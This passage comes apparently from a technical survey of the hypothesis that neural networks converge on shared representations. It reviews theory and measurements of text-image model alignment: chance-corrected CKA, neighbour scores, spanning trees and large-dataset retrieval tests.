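If the representation has 1,000 coordinates, then 1,000 such readings in linearly independent directions determine it completely. Suppose another model of the same width gives every word the same probability as the first model does after every text. All its readings then match too, so its representation can differ only by an invertible linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) set out this result, which earlier researchers had proved, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They note that language models easily have enough independent directions, since GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has far fewer coordinates.

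A linear map would then be enough to transfer a probe from one language model to another. But the result covers only the final representation, so earlier layers can still vary as freely as the hidden layer in the elephant example. It also assumes that the two models' probabilities are exactly equal, which is never true of real models.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can give nearly equal probabilities and still have different representations, if closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. For example, one model's inputs might form clusters around a circle, each beside the vector for its correct answer, while a second model has the same clusters and answer vectors in a shuffled order. If all the answer vectors become longer, both models become almost certain of every correct answer, and the divergence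 between them shrinks towards zero. Yet the arrangements of the inputs don't change, and no linear map turns one into the other. The way a model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers helps identify its representation, such as whether it gives "wolf" or "bus" a higher probability for a picture of a dog. But when those probabilities are tiny, they barely affect the divergence.

The same thing can happen in practice. Nielsen and colleagues found that some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar representations. Language models may be less prone to this, because most texts have several plausible next words and a good model has to spread its probability among them. Nielsen and colleagues also devised a stricter measure of distance between models, based on log-probabilities, for which closeness does guarantee similar representations.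 On synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, likewise found that representations came closer to matching, up to a linear map, as networks and datasets grew. On this account, models agree because they share an objective, and scale helps by bringing them closer to the conditions of the theorem.

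*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* attributes convergence to the amount of data. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of a network's parameters and updates it on the evidence. As data accumulate, the probability concentrates on the settings that best approximate the true distribution. Networks flexible enough to approximate it well must then learn the same function and, on this account, similar representations. Going from the same function to similar representations requires an extra condition like the ones above, because networks that compute the same function can still have different hidden layers.

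Under the same work's "disunion theorem", models that differ in how well they can approximate the data learn distinct representations, and the separation grows exponentially with dataset size. If this carries over to real networks, more data would make the representations of two large models more similar, but those of a large model and a small one less similar. That would be bad for researchers who study small models to save money and hope to apply the findings to large ones.

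### How co-occurrence could give text and images the same structure

A text model and an image model share no inputs or outputs, so nothing so far explains why their representations should be similar. Huh and colleagues propose one possible explanation, based on an idealised world. In this world, separate events happen one after another. Each event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either.

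A contrastive learner receives pairs of photographs. Some are real pairs, taken close together in time, and the others are random. The network learns to tell them apart by giving each photograph a vector, so that two photographs have a large inner product if they are likely to be a real pair. The ideal inner product is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real. If a fraction q of the training pairs are real, this is

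f(a) · f(b) = log [q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b))] = PMI(a, b) + log [q / (1 − q)]

P(a, b) is the probability that a real pair consists of a and b, and P(a) P(b) is the probability that a random pair does. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is zero if two events occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. The earlier comparison of pixel colours also used PMI. The last term is the same for every pair.

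Here is an invented world with four equally common events. In a marsh, a crane wades and a frog jumps. On a building site, a crane lifts a girder and a truck delivers gravel. A photographer collects 160 real pairs, counted in both orders:

| | Wading crane | Frog | Lifting crane | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wading crane | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Frog | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Lifting crane | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
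| Truck | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

If events were paired by chance, each cell would contain 10 pairs. Using logarithms to base 2, the PMI is therefore 1 for an event paired with itself, 0 for two different events in the same place, and −1 for events in different places. Adding 80 random pairs, five to each cell, makes q two-thirds and the constant term 1. The learner then sees the wading crane with the frog in 10 real pairs and 5 random ones. The odds are 2 to 1, and their logarithm is 1, which equals the PMI of 0 plus the constant. For the wading crane and the truck, the odds are even and the logarithm is 0. Vectors with these inner products exist. The two marsh events are 60 degrees apart, as are the two building-site events, and each marsh event is at right angles to each building-site event.

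Suppose another learner reads captions of the same kinds of events, from a record of 320 pairs. If each event has its own caption, the observed counts and the counts expected by chance both double, so the PMI stays the same. The text learner therefore ends up with the same inner products as the image learner, and its vectors can differ from the image learner's only by a rotation or reflection.

But suppose the writer captions both crane events "a crane at work". This caption accounts for half of all observations. It occurs with the frog 20 + 10 = 30 times, compared with the 40 expected by chance, so the PMI is log₂(30/40), or −0.42.

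| Pair of events | PMI from photographs | PMI from separate captions | PMI with one caption for both cranes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wading crane and frog | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Wading crane and truck | −1 | −1 | −0.42 |
| Wading crane and lifting crane | −1 | −1 | 0.32 |
| Frog and truck | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The image learner still places the wading crane closer to the frog than to the truck. The text learner places it equally far from both, at the same point as the lifting crane. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the captions don't contain the missing information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, so they tested whether longer captions increased similarity.

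Even with perfect captions, the argument requires a set of vectors that reproduces the PMI table. Huh and colleagues prove that one exists if each event recurs alongside itself often enough and the PMIs of different events fall within a narrow range. For a range of fixed width, the recurrence their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of events. The four-event world fails this condition but still has suitable vectors, so the condition is stricter than necessary. More importantly, the proof covers contrastive learners, while ordinary language models learn by predicting the next word. In this argument, the similarity comes from the objective and the statistics of the world, and scale only helps a network get closer to the optimum.

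### A theorem about training pairs

In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved a similar result for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA also learns from pairs of related inputs. One term in the loss makes the two representations in each pair similar, and another keeps the network from giving every input the same representation. One way to do the latter is whitening, which requires every coordinate of the representation to have mean zero and variance one, and no two coordinates to be correlated.

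The theorem depends on how the pairs are chosen. LeCun and Balestriero call pairs "good views" if they are separate observations of one scene or of related scenes, such as two people's captions for the same photograph. "Bad views" are altered copies of a single observation, such as two crops of a photograph or one sentence with different words masked.

The proof assumes that every state of the world has exactly one photograph and one caption. An image network and a text network then each assign a vector to every state. If any two states are paired as often in the image data as in the caption data, the two networks are minimising the same loss over the same set of functions. If that loss has a single minimum, apart from rotations, and training succeeds fully, both networks reach it, and their representations are the same up to a single rotation.

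The argument for convergence depends almost entirely on the loss having a unique minimum. The best coordinates for a whitened JEPA are the patterns whose values correlate most strongly between the two members of a training pair. With k coordinates, the solution is unique up to rotation if the k-th highest correlation is above the next one, a condition called a spectral gap.

The four-event world shows why the gap matters when its co-occurrence counts are used as the training pairs. The pattern that separates the marsh from the building site has a correlation of 1/2, while the patterns that separate the wading crane from the frog and the lifting crane from the truck each have a correlation of 1/4. Every network with one coordinate will use it to separate the marsh from the building site, though the sign may differ. With two coordinates, the two weaker patterns tie for the second coordinate.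 One network can separate the wading crane from the frog and leave the lifting crane and the truck at the same point, while another does the reverse. Both networks have the lowest possible loss, but no rotation turns one's representation into the other's.

In practice, image pairs and text pairs never link exactly the same states. For this case, LeCun and Balestriero prove a limit on the root-mean-square distance between the two representations after the best rotation:

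distance ≤ (2√2 / δ) ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ are tables, one for each modality, of how often training pairs link each pair of states, adjusted for how common the states are, and δ is the gap. In 300 randomly generated small worlds, the distance never exceeded 18% of this limit.

In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) points out that if the "two observations of one scene" come from exactly the same state, the training pairs never link different states. Every pattern then has a correlation of 1, and the gap disappears. In the four-event world, two networks with a single coordinate could both have zero loss even if one separated the marsh from the building site and the other separated both cranes from the frog and the truck. The theorem is still true, but it is informative only if some pairs link different but related states. The general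 definition that LeCun and Balestriero use allows such pairs.

The networks in the experiments also used a different safeguard from whitening, one that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, proves that good views don't guarantee a unique solution in this case. Representing some irrelevant detail, such as a caption's wording, can make the distribution more Gaussian, and this benefit can outweigh the penalty for pulling paired captions apart. In Xu's 512-dimensional example, irrelevant detail is guaranteed to account for only 0.015% of the representation's variance. This rules out a general guarantee of exact agreement, but it doesn't show that networks disagree much in practice.

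Next-token prediction doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well. LeCun and Balestriero show that its loss also splits into two parts, one pulling the representation of a text towards the vector for its next token and one preventing collapse. But the training pair is a text and its continuation, which share an author and style as well as a subject. Representing the style helps the network predict the continuation, and an image model has no corresponding feature. In a small artificial task, Xu found that a JEPA represented the scene more faithfully than a next-token model but was worse at predicting tokens. Because the theorem doesn't cover next-token prediction, LeCun and Balestriero treated its expected disadvantage as a hypothesis to test.

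One experiment started with 29,000 Flickr photographs, each with five human captions. It trained an image network and several equal-sized text networks separately, then measured neighbour scores with k = 10 on 1,000 test pairs, where chance is 0.01. A text network trained on different captions of the same photograph scored 0.062 against the image network. One trained on altered copies of single captions scored 0.047, and a next-token model scored 0.042. Letting the next-token model read two captions of the same photograph in a row raised its score only to 0.043. So training data that shows which captions belong together isn't enough unless the training objective uses that information.

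The larger experiments used texts describing up to 940 million web images. On the Wikipedia benchmark of Huh and colleagues, the 109-million-parameter text JEPA scored 0.184 for alignment with DINOv2, while a next-token model of the same size trained on the same texts scored 0.111. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest language model in the comparison, scored 0.154.

The 42-fold difference in training samples comes from comparing a JEPA that scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples with that next-token model, which had seen 900 million. The ratio is rough because LeCun and Balestriero didn't score the next-token model at any earlier point, and it may have reached the same level sooner. Each JEPA sample also contained three texts, so the ratio falls to 14 if one counts tokens instead of samples.

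The source of the texts is a bigger problem for the comparison with Qwen. An image captioner built on CLIP wrote two of the three texts for each web image, so the text JEPA learned partly from descriptions by a network that had processed the images. A JEPA trained without the captioner's texts, on the original web text and a paraphrase of it, scored 0.060 instead of 0.107. The comparison between objectives is less affected, because the next-token model was trained on the same machine-written descriptions.

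### Structure in the data

Other explanations start from the data. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy suppose that each thing has a small number of attributes. A lemon, for example, is yellow, sour and a fruit. They model a representation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. The directions and weights vary between models, but the attributes depend only on the input. Inputs with many attributes in common should therefore be neighbours in any good model, even if the exact distances differ between models.

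Size helps because a wider network has room for more nearly perpendicular directions, so attributes interfere less with one another, and because more training data reduces the noise. To test the effect of data, Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, on common English words. Agreement was higher for more frequent words, and the noise seemed to fall with the square root of frequency, as ordinary sampling error does, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. This evidence is only suggestive, because frequent words also differ from rare ones in other ways.

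The model also assumes much of what it is meant to explain, which is that different networks pick out the same attributes. This assumption is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads any capable learner towards certain concepts.

In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain similar representations specifically for networks trained on next-token prediction. They built pairs of artificial languages in which a tree of rules generates each sentence. The languages in a pair share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but differ in the lower rules, which stand for vocabulary and local grammar. The best possible predictor works up the tree from the words to the abstract content, then back down to the next word. If a network carries out these steps in successive layers, its middle layers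 should contain the content the languages share.

Small transformers trained on the artificial languages largely fitted this prediction. Their representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, even when a separate model had learned each language. Similarity was also higher for languages that shared more rules. A transformer with too little training data learns only the lower rules, so it does not learn the ones that the languages share. This gives a specific reason for language models to become more similar as they learn from more data.

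The layer pattern also appears in a real language model, OLMo-3-7B, when it processes English and Polish, but this compares two languages within one model. The evidence for separately trained models comes from the artificial languages. Even within one model, similar neighbours didn't guarantee shared directions. The model represented the two languages along the same directions only when enough of its training text mixed them, so a probe trained on one language might fail on the other without an adjustment.

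### Scale, data or objective

Network size is itself a cause of convergence only in the capacity and simplicity arguments. The task and Bayesian arguments rely mainly on the amount and variety of data, along with a network large enough to learn from it. Bangachev, Doshi and their colleagues attribute similarity to the structure of the data. In the PMI derivation, the identifiability results and the JEPA theorem, representations agree because the networks minimise the same objective, and a larger network or more data brings them closer to the minimum.

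LeCun and Balestriero also report an experiment that helps separate these causes for text and images. They trained a text network on the texts of between 0.41 million and 50.9 million web images. As the number of images increased, the network's similarity to DINOv2 stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 without good views, but rose from 0.090 to 0.115 with them. So more varied data increased similarity only when the training objective could make use of it.

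Two companies' language models have nearly the same objective, and their training texts probably overlap a good deal. The explanations based on data and objectives therefore predict considerable similarity between the models even at modest sizes. For the team that has spent a year studying one company's model, the main risk would be that the other company trains differently. A large difference in size could also matter, if the disunion theorem applies to real language models. But researchers can infer little from these theorems about the middle layers of two separately trained language models, so they have to measure how similar those layers are.

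## Shared neighbours and shared distances

Most similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Larger models have more layers and wider ones, which both raise scores by chance, so a graph of similarity against size may show convergence that isn't there. Gröger and colleagues worked out how these effects arise, proposed a correction, and used it to repeat the comparison of text and images. Their result started an argument in 2026 about whether models come to share distances or only neighbours.

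### How width raises a score

CKA compares two models' tables of pairwise similarities, which include each item's similarity to itself. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the similarities between different items are small compared with each item's similarity to itself. Two unrelated models can therefore have very similar tables just because each item resembles itself in both.

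The effect is easy to estimate in an idealised case. Suppose two models each give n items random vectors with d independent coordinates of variance one. The n diagonal entries are about d in both tables, so they add nd² to the top of the CKA formula, while the products of the other entries roughly cancel out. On the bottom, the diagonal again contributes nd², but the other entries contribute about n²d, because there are nearly n² of them and their squares average d. The score is therefore about

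nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

which is close to d/n if there are many more items than dimensions. With 1,024 items, it is 0.16 for a width of 192, 0.50 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. The models in the text-and-image comparison cover roughly this range of widths.

Real representations have a lower chance level, because most of their variation lies along relatively few directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA over all possible shufflings of the n items as √(p₁p₂)/(n − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' effective dimensions. A model's effective dimension counts directions according to how much variation lies along them. If both models had an effective dimension of 50 and were compared on 1,024 items, their chance level would be about 0.05, however wide their layers were.

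Greater width also inflates the similarity score of models that really are similar. Suppose two models share a signal that makes up half of each one's variance, and the rest is unrelated noise. Their true CKA is 0.25, but Gröger and colleagues prove that the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider if the number of items stays fixed.

The neighbour score mostly avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width. In the text-and-image comparison, that level is about 0.01. RSA with a rank correlation also has a chance level near zero, but Procrustes similarity rises with width much as CKA does.

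### How searching for the best layers raises it further

Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. A 12-layer image model and a 24-layer language model have 288 pairs, and replacing the language model with an 80-layer one raises this to 960.

Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated models with M pairs of layers, the expected maximum is at most

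average chance score + C × σ × √(log M)

where σ measures how much the chance scores vary and C is a constant. This is an upper limit, and the real increase is usually smaller because neighbouring layers are alike. The square root of a logarithm also grows slowly. Going from 288 pairs to 960 raises the second term by only about 10%. Depth matters more for CKA because deeper models also tend to be wider, so the search covers more layer pairs and many of them have a higher chance level to begin with.

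### Moving the zero

The correction is a permutation test, a standard statistical method, applied to the whole procedure that produced the score. For a language model and an image model, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score exactly as it will be reported. If that means trying every pair of layers and keeping the maximum, do so.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
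3. Recompute the final score, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeat this with several hundred different shuffles.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and find the 95th percentile. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores. It becomes the new zero.
5. Rescale the real score so that this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If the real score is below the threshold, report 0.

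For a score whose maximum is 1, the last step is

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The third step corrects for depth. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, unrelated random "models" with more layers still scored higher.

With these invented numbers, the neighbour score hardly changes because its threshold is low. The larger model has a higher CKA but a lower calibrated score, because the CKA threshold has risen faster than CKA itself.

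| | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| CKA, smaller model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CKA, larger model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

### The comparison of text and images, repeated

Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 image models, which made 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

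| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs, all involving DINOv2, because that measure takes much longer to calibrate.

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, so the models do share some of their overall geometry. But the tendency for more capable language models to share more of it with image models mostly disappeared.

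The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so some of it remains. How much that remainder means is hard to say, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models and so are far from independent. The fall is good evidence that width and depth had inflated the CKA trend, but weaker evidence that no trend exists.

The pattern was similar for videos and their descriptions. The calibrated neighbour score rose with language-model capability when the video model was one of the two largest, but calibrated CKA showed no trend. Smaller video models seemed to limit the similarity no matter how capable the language model was.

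### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships". They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*. Under this hypothesis, good language and image models increasingly both represent a lighthouse as close to a harbour, but the distance between the two, and their distances from a violin, may differ from model to model.

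The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one. Two models with the same distances between items must also have the same neighbours for each item, but models with the same neighbours can have different distances. In the five-word example, models A and C have the same nearest neighbours, though the wolf is six times as far from the dog in C as in A. Evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis is therefore compatible with the Platonic one, and Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement rather than a refutation.

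They also tested whether models agree on the distances between close neighbours, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to items very close together. At its narrowest setting, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. But this test may be too narrow to detect much. If almost every pair of different items counts as having no similarity, each table contains little besides the items' similarity to themselves, leaving little to compare.

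They caution that nobody knows what score should count as "the same representation", so they can report whether calibrated evidence of convergence is present but can't prove or disprove convergence. They also note that their test assumes the items are interchangeable. If the dataset contained many near-identical pictures of the same few subjects, shuffling freely would give the wrong chance level, and they would have to shuffle within or between groups instead. They leave open why neighbours should converge when distances don't.

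### Neighbours across the whole dataset

In September 2026, You and colleagues objected that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on them. If the trend holds under one measure and weakens under the other, either difference could be the reason.

To separate them, they needed a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other. To build one, sort all pairs of items by distance and work upwards from the closest, linking each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects them. With n items, the tree always has n − 1 links. The similarity of two models is then the share of links that their trees have in common:

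tree overlap = number of shared links / (n − 1)

In model A of the five-word example, the tree links dog to cat, car to bus, dog to wolf, and cat to car. Model C has the same four links, so the overlap is 1, although the CKA between A and C is only 0.52. The tree describes the whole dataset because it has to connect the animals to the vehicles. It does this by linking cat to car, even though neither word is the other's nearest neighbour.

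On the same 204 pairs of language and image models, calibrated tree overlap generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. The pairs ranked almost identically on the two measures (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and across the whole dataset.

Next they added distances. They kept the same neighbours and the same tree links, but counted each shared one only to the extent that the two models agreed on its length. They first divided each model's distances by its own 90th percentile, so that overall scale wouldn't matter. If one model's length is then r times the other's, with r at least 1, the shared link counts as

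weight = r^(−1/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. Applied directly to the coordinates of A and C, whose four shared links differ in length by factors of about 2.4 or 2.5, the test lowers the tree overlap from 1 to 0.40 at τ = 1 and to almost nothing at τ = 0.1.

For the real models, the percentages below show how much of the average calibrated score remained.

| τ | Weight of a link if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score left | Tree overlap left |
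|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global measures fell almost together, which supports the argument that the important difference is between relations and distances. The fall itself is not very informative, because any imperfect match will lose nearly all its weight if the test is strict enough. Models would score about 39% at τ = 0.1, the figure reported, if they disagreed by 10% on the distance to every neighbour they shared. Two models could agree this closely without having learned much in common, because distances in high-dimensional spaces are often all much the same.

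Similarity rises less consistently with language-model size when the score takes distances into account. You et al. measured the rank correlation between size and similarity within each family of models. For the plain neighbour score, it averaged 0.91. It fell to 0.74 at τ = 1, 0.38 at τ = 0.1 and 0.29 at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001. For tree overlap, it fell from 0.77 to 0.13. Shrinking every score by the same factor would have left these correlations unchanged, so a uniform drop in scores can't explain the weaker trend.

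When the image model grows, the trend weakens less under moderate tests, but not under the strictest. The correlation for the neighbour score was 0.76 without distances, 0.71 at τ = 0.1 and 0.36 at τ = 0.0001. For tree overlap it was 0.89, 0.72 and −0.17, the largest fall of all. The results therefore show that distances converge less reliably than neighbours, though they may still converge to some extent. The trend also weakened when the team used cosine similarity instead of distance, and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

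You and colleagues note that the spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure. The tree is global in the sense that its links together connect the whole dataset, but most of those links can be short.

### One ordering for all the tests

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that studies had reached conflicting conclusions about the same models because they were asking for different kinds of agreement. They proposed arranging the tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. If we ask for exact agreement, the main ones run from strongest to weakest like this:

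- The two models agree on every distance. The idealised learners of Huh and colleagues would do this.
- They agree on every distance once one model is rescaled. A CKA of 1 requires this.
- They put all the distances in the same order, from shortest to longest. A rank-based RSA of 1 requires this.
- Each item ranks the other items by closeness in the same order.
- Each item has the same k nearest neighbours. A neighbour score of 1 requires this.

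The spanning tree doesn't fit into this single line. The order of all distances determines the tree, but two models can have identical neighbours and different trees, or the reverse. The tests therefore form a branching structure that Shi and colleagues call a lattice, a mathematical ordering in which any two tests can be combined into a stronger one (pass both) and a weaker one (pass either).

Two models that agree on distances are guaranteed to agree on neighbours only if the distances match exactly. Real scores allow some tolerance, so a lenient test of distances can accept two models that a strict test of neighbours rejects. For example, an item's tenth and eleventh neighbours may be almost equally close and swap places from one model to the other.

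Huh and colleagues made a claim that belongs at the top of this ordering, but their evidence came from the neighbour score, near the bottom. That evidence could be sound without supporting the stronger claim. Shi and colleagues propose that such differences explain the conflict. This is one part of their Lattice Representation Hypothesis, and the other part is about training.

### What the spanning trees mostly measure

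The ordering also helps explain why tree overlap and the neighbour score agree so closely. The link between an item and its nearest neighbour always belongs to the spanning tree, because it is that item's shortest link. In the five-word example, three of the four links join a word to its nearest neighbour, all except the one from cat to car.

Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs of language and image models on 2,047 items. Links between nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the links that the models' spanning trees had in common. They also made up about 85% of each tree, so the high share is largely a property of spanning trees in general. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures whether two models agree on each item's single nearest neighbour.

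Only the remaining links could show agreement beyond local neighbourhoods. In at least 93% of pairs, the models shared more of these links than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger models shared more of them. The rising trend in tree overlap may therefore come mainly from nearest neighbours, which weakens the case that convergence extends across the whole dataset.

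### Whether the correction removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned the evidence that CKA stops rising after calibration. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if the two models are most alike at other layers. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the best score does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one for the same models.

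They tested this by comparing four families of language models with the image models. The trend here is the average rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA across all pairs of layers.

| Language models | Parameters | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
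| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia because the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. In the other families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. When the team compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They concluded that whether global geometry converges remains an open question.

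The correction's threshold is still right for testing whether a maximum over layers is higher than chance would produce. But using the calibrated maximum to track how similarity changes with model size is a problem, because it combines the score at one pair of layers with the chance level at another. Comparing layers fixed in advance avoids this problem, at the risk of choosing layers where the models happen not to match.

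The data are also limited, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. One result is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, so calibration should barely affect its trend, and in the four families it didn't. Yet Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced the correlation between debiased CKA and capability from 0.65 to −0.01 across their pairs.

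More worryingly, the trend with size can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large coordinates before scaling each vector to length one, and the later studies did the same. Halfway through the BLOOMZ models, with capping and after subtracting chance, CKA and the neighbour score both rose with size, with trends of 0.70 and 0.84. When Shi and colleagues skipped the capping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. This is one family at one depth, but the reversal also affects the neighbour score, whose trend had held under every other correction, so the trends need checking in more models before anyone relies on them.

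### Why neighbours might match when distances don't

One simple explanation would be that models put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently. For example, one model might stretch small distances more and another large ones. A single increasing function would then convert one model's distances into the other's, and both models would have the same neighbours and spanning trees.

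Shi and colleagues proved that different training objectives can produce this result for idealised learners in a small artificial world. They computed the best possible solution for each of two contrastive objectives instead of training networks. As the data grow, the order of all distances becomes the same in both solutions, but one objective compresses long distances relative to the other, and more data doesn't remove this difference. With about 17 billion examples per solution, 94 of 96 pairs of solutions had exactly the same order of distances among eight test items. No pair did with 270 million or fewer.

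Real models don't fit this explanation well. When the team converted image models' distances into language models' distances, a curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did. The prediction also failed when the team trained actual image networks with the two contrastive objectives. None of the 64 pairs passed the test, even on neighbours. So models with similar neighbours place many pairs of items differently, rather than just stretching a common set of distances, and the neighbour score misses some of these differences.

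Training procedure is another possible explanation, at least for networks trained on the same kind of data. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. With weight decay, the distances in two runs reliably matched to within the chosen tolerance from about 4,000 examples upwards, but without it they never did, however much data the networks saw. In a nine-number layer near the output of some image classifiers trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, but weight decay made their distances match more closely. This suggests that two companies' models could have the same neighbours but different distances because of a routine training setting.

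### Where the parties stand

The argument so far is about text against images or video, and the main positions are these:

| Work | What models converge on | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | A shared statistical model of the world | Ideal learners would agree on all of them |
| Gröger and colleagues | Which items are close neighbours | Little evidence of convergence after correcting for chance |
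| You and colleagues | Which items are related, both nearby and across the dataset | Much weaker convergence, especially under strict tests |
| Shi and colleagues | Different things under different tests, with training affecting which tests models pass | Still open |

Nobody in this argument disputes that the language and image models share more neighbours than chance would produce. The finding that this overlap rises with model size is also well supported when the vectors are prepared in the usual way, though ten neighbours among 1,024 items is a fairly coarse test. Whether the models also share distances is harder to settle with the present data. A better test would use many more items than the models have dimensions, which would directly lower CKA's chance level. It would also include model families with more than three sizes, and fix the layers and the preparation of the vectors before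 looking at any scores.

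## How fine the agreement is, within and across kinds of data

Suppose a dataset includes a photograph of a lighthouse with the caption "Lighthouse in Brittany, built in 1835". If the dataset has only 1,024 assorted items, it may contain two or three other lighthouses, so most of the item's ten nearest neighbours must be harbours, ships and beaches. A text model and an image model will share several of these neighbours if both can distinguish seaside scenes from football teams and oil paintings. A dataset of 15 million items may contain thousands of lighthouses. The image model's ten nearest neighbours might all be white towers photographed from the same angle under a grey sky, while the text model's might be captions about Breton lighthouses of the same period. Both lists make sense, but they may have no items in common.

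With k = 10, the neighbour score uses about 1% of a dataset of 1,024 items, but less than a millionth of a dataset of 15 million. It therefore tests agreement on broad categories in the small dataset and on fine detail in the large one.

### Searching among millions

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets to test how detailed the agreement between text and image models is. Their team includes Efros, the critic of the original hypothesis. They began with the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues, but looked for each item's neighbours in larger collections, first a million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web. In their main comparison, between DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At 0.008, the two models share about one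 neighbour for every 12 pictures, even though each picture has ten.

To check whether the fall simply meant that a larger dataset is a harder test for any two models, the team ran the same test on pairs of models of the same modality. Their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 and at most halved, while the text-image score for the single nearest neighbour fell about fiftyfold. However, most of these pairs were closely related. The language models were two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and one image pair was two sizes of DINOv2. Only the pair of DINOv2 and CLIP had no training recipe in common, and its score was lower but still fairly stable. The test shows that two models can agree on fine detail in a large dataset, but not that any two language models will.

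The text-image score also held steady as the dataset grew when k was set to 1% of the items, which means comparing lists of 10,000 neighbours among a million items. So the two models share broad groupings that don't depend on the size of the dataset.

This changes how we should read the Aristotelian hypothesis, which rests on ten neighbours among about a thousand items. Koepke and colleagues argue that these neighbourhoods are too large to be local, and that the agreement that survived the correction for chance was on broad categories. The trend for more capable models to agree more seems to be equally coarse. Among a million items, it disappeared at k = 10 neighbours and came back when k was 1% of the dataset.

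The team also ruled out some mundane explanations for the falling score. The score still fell when they chose the best pair of layers again for each dataset size, and when they replaced DINOv2 with other image models or OpenLLaMA with Gemma or Mistral. They then had Google's Gemini write new captions, averaging 478 words, for the million Wikipedia pictures. The longer captions raised the scores at every size but didn't stop the decline.

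### Several captions for one picture

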